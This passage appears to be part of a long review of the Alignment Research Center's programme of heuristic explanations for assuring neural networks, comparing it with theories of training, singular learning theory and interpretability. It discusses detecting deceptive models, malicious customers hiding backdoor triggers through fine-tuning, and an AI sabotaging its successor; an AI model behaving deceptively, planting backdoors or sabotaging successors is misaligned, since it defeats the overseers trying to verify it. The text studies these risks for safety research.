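Matolcsi puts the ambitious plan's chance of success at about zero, while his colleagues usually said 10 to 20%. He admits that his figure may sound overconfident, but says that if it were any higher, the stakes would oblige him to return to ARC. His estimate is therefore partly a decision not to let a small chance of an enormous benefit determine his career, and it may be lower than the one he would give if no decision depended on it.

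Christiano, whose own estimate is about 10%, calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*. All of these estimates are personal judgments about a research programme, made without a track record of similar programmes to draw on, and they don't measure how safe a model would be if the programme succeeded. Even the optimists at ARC think the full plan will probably fail, and most of them work on it because of how valuable success would be.

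In his reply to Matolcsi, Hilton said that for him the best argument for the research was its intermediate goal of a formal framework for heuristic arguments that is good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He found this a better argument than the full plan or the hope that something useful would turn up along the way. He thinks such a framework would very likely be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of a network's internals would be. On this view, low probability estimation and anomaly detection are proofs of concept that ARC could revise or replace.

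Matolcsi agreed that the framework would be exciting in itself, but asked what it could be used for if it couldn't handle facts learned from data. After discussing this with colleagues, Hilton could suggest only cases where both the catastrophe and the inputs are formally defined, and he did not find these especially compelling. He still thought it would be easier to work out what a heuristic explanation is before deciding how to treat real data, but he now saw some value in working on both at once.

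## Whether explaining single models avoids the need for a theory of training

The framework Hilton hopes for would explain networks one at a time. A theory of training would instead predict what kind of network training will produce from a given dataset, architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers and connections) and learning algorithm. If such a theory showed that a certain way of training practically never produces deceptive models, a developer could trust a model trained that way without analysing it. Nobody has such a theory, so ARC's approach would have a large advantage if it could do without one.

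### What a theory of training would predict

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a theory called learning mechanics is emerging. Its successes so far concern the broad course of training. For example, if developers double both the size of each training step and the number of examples per step, and take half as many steps, training follows nearly the same course. Another result lets developers tune the step size on a small network and use it on a much wider one. The loss of large models also falls along a regular curve as developers add data and computing power, but no theory can yet reliably predict how steep that curve will be in realistic settings.

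Simon and colleagues want the theory to predict coarse statistics and average behaviour, like the branches of physics that describe large numbers of particles without following each one. They don't want it to describe everything, because a fully detailed description would be as large as the thing it describes and of little use. ARC wants a description nearly that detailed, for an algorithm to use. If one input in a billion triggers a hidden behaviour, the model's average performance hardly changes, so a coarse theory would probably leave that behaviour out.

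Even a much more detailed theory might not settle whether one particular model is safe. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that two networks can do equally well on the training data but work differently inside, and so behave differently on new inputs. It concludes that safety requires understanding how data shapes a network's internal structure. But if a theory predicted that one training run in 100 produces a deceptive model, a developer would still have to find out whether her own model was deceptive. The theory could replace an analysis of her model only if it predicted a negligible chance of deception.

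### What ARC holds fixed

ARC's programme doesn't require predicting what training will produce. The "train and explain" conjecture allows a different estimator for each architecture and a different explainer for each training algorithm. The explainer produces a new explanation for each model. The training data count as part of the algorithm, so changing the dataset may require a new explainer.

Following the actual training run is a particular advantage in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that the model then helps shape its own training data, and that any theory has to account for this. An explainer only has to deal with the actions the model took.

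Somebody still has to write an explainer that recognises whatever structure training produces. In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, Winer admits that ARC lacks "a periodic table of every type of structure" and a good way to encode structure. Such a table would be a large part of a theory of training. ARC could do without it if a general search found structure of any type, much as gradient descent finds useful mechanisms that nobody listed in advance. In an older post, ARC hoped to make this possible by formally defining a good explanation, which would turn finding one into a search problem with a measurable goal.

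### What ARC assumes about training

The search for an explanation has to keep up with training. ARC hopes, but has not proved, that each small change to the weights needs only a similarly small change to the explanation. Suppose training tries about 1,000 random changes to the weights at each step before it finds a good one. An explainer with similar compute can try about 1,000 changes to the explanation, so it keeps up only if at least one of them accounts for the new weights. Gradient descent is harder to analyse because it adjusts all the weights at once, but ARC finds it very plausible that the argument extends to it.

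This general claim about training would be false if a small change to the weights sometimes required a long search for a new explanation. Simon and colleagues cite several studies of sudden transitions, in which a network quickly acquires a new mechanism. The mechanism may build up gradually before it affects performance, so these studies don't refute the claim. But an explainer seems most likely to fall behind during these transitions, and any mistake could persist because each update starts from the previous explanation.

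The conjecture's guarantee of accuracy also applies to an average over many training runs. Suppose that a typical model fails once in 1,000 uses and that the estimator can take as long as 10,000 runs of the model. If we write a failure as 1 and anything else as 0, the variance of the output is about 0.001. The estimator's squared error, averaged over training runs, can then be up to 0.001/10,000, or 10^-7. An estimator that was exactly right about 999 models in 1,000 would meet this condition even if it underestimated the last one's failure rate by one percentage point, because 0.01²/1,000 is also 10^-7. Ordinary testing would catch this error, since the last model would fail about 110 times in 10,000 random tests instead of the 10 expected from the estimate.

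The main version of the matching sampling principle does cover every choice of weights, but it doesn't promise that anyone can find the explanation.

### Whether a universal estimator would be a theory of learning

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) might not need a separate estimator for each architecture. ARC's *Competing with sampling* treats a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, as an architecture and the program as its weights, with a limit of a million steps. An estimator for this machine could estimate the average output of any program within the limit, given a good explanation of it. Any network can be written as a program only slightly longer than its list of weights, so this one estimator would be enough to establish the main principle for every architecture.

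A universal estimator would amount to a general theory of computation, since it would turn the structure of any program into predictions. It would not directly predict which structures gradient descent produces, but training is also a computation. We could write a program that takes a random seed, trains a network, tests it on a random input, and outputs 1 if the network fails and 0 otherwise. The program's average output would be the failure rate over all possible training runs, which is the kind of quantity a theory of learning should predict. The universal estimator should be able to estimate this rate, given a high enough limit on the number of steps.

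This would still be a disappointing theory of learning. The principle implies only that an estimate can be as accurate as sampling with the same compute, so matching the accuracy of training and testing 100 networks could take as much compute as training them. Someone would also have to find an explanation of the training program.

ARC has sketched a way to build a universal estimator using compression. It would start with an estimator that needs no explanation but works only on incompressible programs, meaning those that a much shorter program cannot quickly reconstruct. For any other program, the explanation would be a compressed version, which the estimator would analyse instead. ARC hopes that any structure that would make the estimator inaccurate also makes the program compressible. If so, recurrent networks with random weights would be a good test case. They apply the same weights repeatedly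 and can in principle carry out any computation, so an estimator for them would be a major step towards a universal one.

For a trained network, the explanation would then be a short recipe for producing the weights. Winer sees a connection between finding this recipe and watching the network train, though he says ARC doesn't fully understand it. If he is right, explaining a single model would partly mean describing a process that could have produced it, and so would differ less from a theory of training. ARC doesn't know whether an explainer could find the recipe as quickly as training finds the weights.

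A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) bird's-eye view of its research likes ARC's ideas but would prefer a less ambitious programme. The commenter wants ARC to improve and test the assumptions that other researchers already make when they analyse models, instead of treating its own approach as the foundation of a "universal theory of interpretability". Improving and testing those assumptions could be useful even if no universal estimator exists.

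### Other ways to assess a single model

A proof about a finished network requires neither a theory of training nor a record of it. For small transformers that find the largest number in a list, the same proof methods worked on 151 models trained from different seeds, because the models shared a mechanism that researchers had to work out only once. But a proof has to rule out every interaction that could matter. In ARC's example, one unit in an image classifier detects curves and passes its signal to a later curve detector. A guarantee about the later unit would have to show that no "anti-early curve detector" elsewhere cancels the signal. People who study such networks usually assume that no such detector exists until someone finds one, and ARC's heuristic arguments work the same way.

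Most interpretability research aims at explanations that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this aim in *A mathematical philosophy of explanations in mechanistic interpretability*, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. A person who could read a model's plans might recognise a deceptive one even without a catastrophe detector. In its older post, ARC expects a readable explanation to be much harder to find than one that need not be readable. It also thinks that likely forms of interpretability would be enough for its own plans, and that whatever blocks its search for explanations would probably block interpretability too.

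Readable explanations don't usually come with a probability of failure or a test of whether they are complete. According to the summary of Hilton's 2025 talk, the matching sampling principle could help by formally defining mechanistic interpretability. An explanation would then have to support estimates at least as good as those from sampling, whether or not anyone could read it.

Singular learning theory is closer to a theory of training. It studies how a network's loss changes when its weights move slightly. In the version that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe, learning from n examples favours the solution with the lowest value of

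n × loss + λ × ln n.

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how complex a solution is. It is d/2 if the data determine all d of a network's weights, and lower if some weights can change without affecting the loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.001 higher than a complex one, but its λ is 10 lower. The formula favours the simple solution until n reaches about 117,000, and the complex one after that.

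Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the complex solution might produce the behaviour developers want while the simple one is a dangerous shortcut. Training could then settle on the shortcut even though the data specify the right behaviour perfectly. However, most results in singular learning theory apply to Bayesian inference, in which data update a probability distribution over all possible weights, whereas real training uses gradient descent to find one set of weights. In one experiment they cite, though, small transformers did approach a simpler solution before moving to a more complex one.

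Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested how well such measurements track the mechanisms inside a language model. They studied how Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, matches opening and closing brackets. They first identified the parts responsible by disabling or altering them. Then, at 154 points in training, they measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to small changes in the weights of each of its 144 parts. Changes in this sensitivity had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the part's effect on the task, but this largely reflected a trend shared by the whole model. They say that such measurements cannot by themselves show which computation has changed. At best, a developer could use them to notice that something new was forming, but would need another method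 to find out whether it was dangerous.

Such warnings are part of developmental interpretability, which studies networks as they train. The field's central claim, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that many properties that are hard to analyse at a fixed point in training become understandable from how they developed. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes watching for the mechanisms behind deception as they form, instead of waiting to test the finished model. ARC also wants to watch training, but it aims to record the whole mechanism rather than a few summary measurements. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, still lists as open questions whether anyone can track the relevant variables efficiently at scale and whether there is a reliable theory of how to intervene.

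### Fine-tuned models and successors

Developers often fine-tune a model after its main training, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Even a small change to the weights can invalidate an earlier estimate. If fine-tuning made one of the catastrophe detector's three independent conditions always hold, the probability of a catastrophe would rise from 10^-18 to 10^-12. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues report that fine-tuning can easily undo a model's safety training, which suggests that the mechanisms behind good behaviour may be especially fragile.

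The different approaches would leave the developer with different amounts of work:

| Approach | Result for one model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanation | an estimated probability of failure | the explainer updates the explanation and the estimator runs again |
| Proof | a guaranteed bound | someone has to check the new weights, perhaps with the same method |
| Human-readable interpretability | an understanding of some mechanisms | researchers have to check whether those mechanisms have changed |
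| Theory of training | the likely results of a training method | the theory has to cover fine-tuning too |

ARC's approach would work well here if the explainer tracked the model during fine-tuning, because it could start from the existing explanation and would need only about as much computing as the fine-tuning. But customers who download a model and fine-tune it themselves may not run an explainer. An auditor would then have the original explanation and the weights from before and after fine-tuning, but no record of the steps between them. The work on backdoors suggests that a malicious customer might be able to hide a trigger in the change to the weights.

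ARC has acknowledged that an assurance about one model doesn't extend to an AI that the model builds. The assurance could cover deliberate sabotage of the successor, but not honest mistakes. ARC reasons that aligning a successor is another challenge, and that even an aligned AI may fail at it. ARC would offer its methods to AIs that do AI research, as it does to human researchers.

Each successor would therefore need its own explanation. If it had the same architecture and training algorithm as the first model, developers could reuse the estimator and the explainer. If the first model had invented a new training algorithm, someone would have to write a new explainer, even with a universal estimator. An AI might write it faster than people could, but the estimator doesn't check whether an explanation is true, so people would have to trust that AI.
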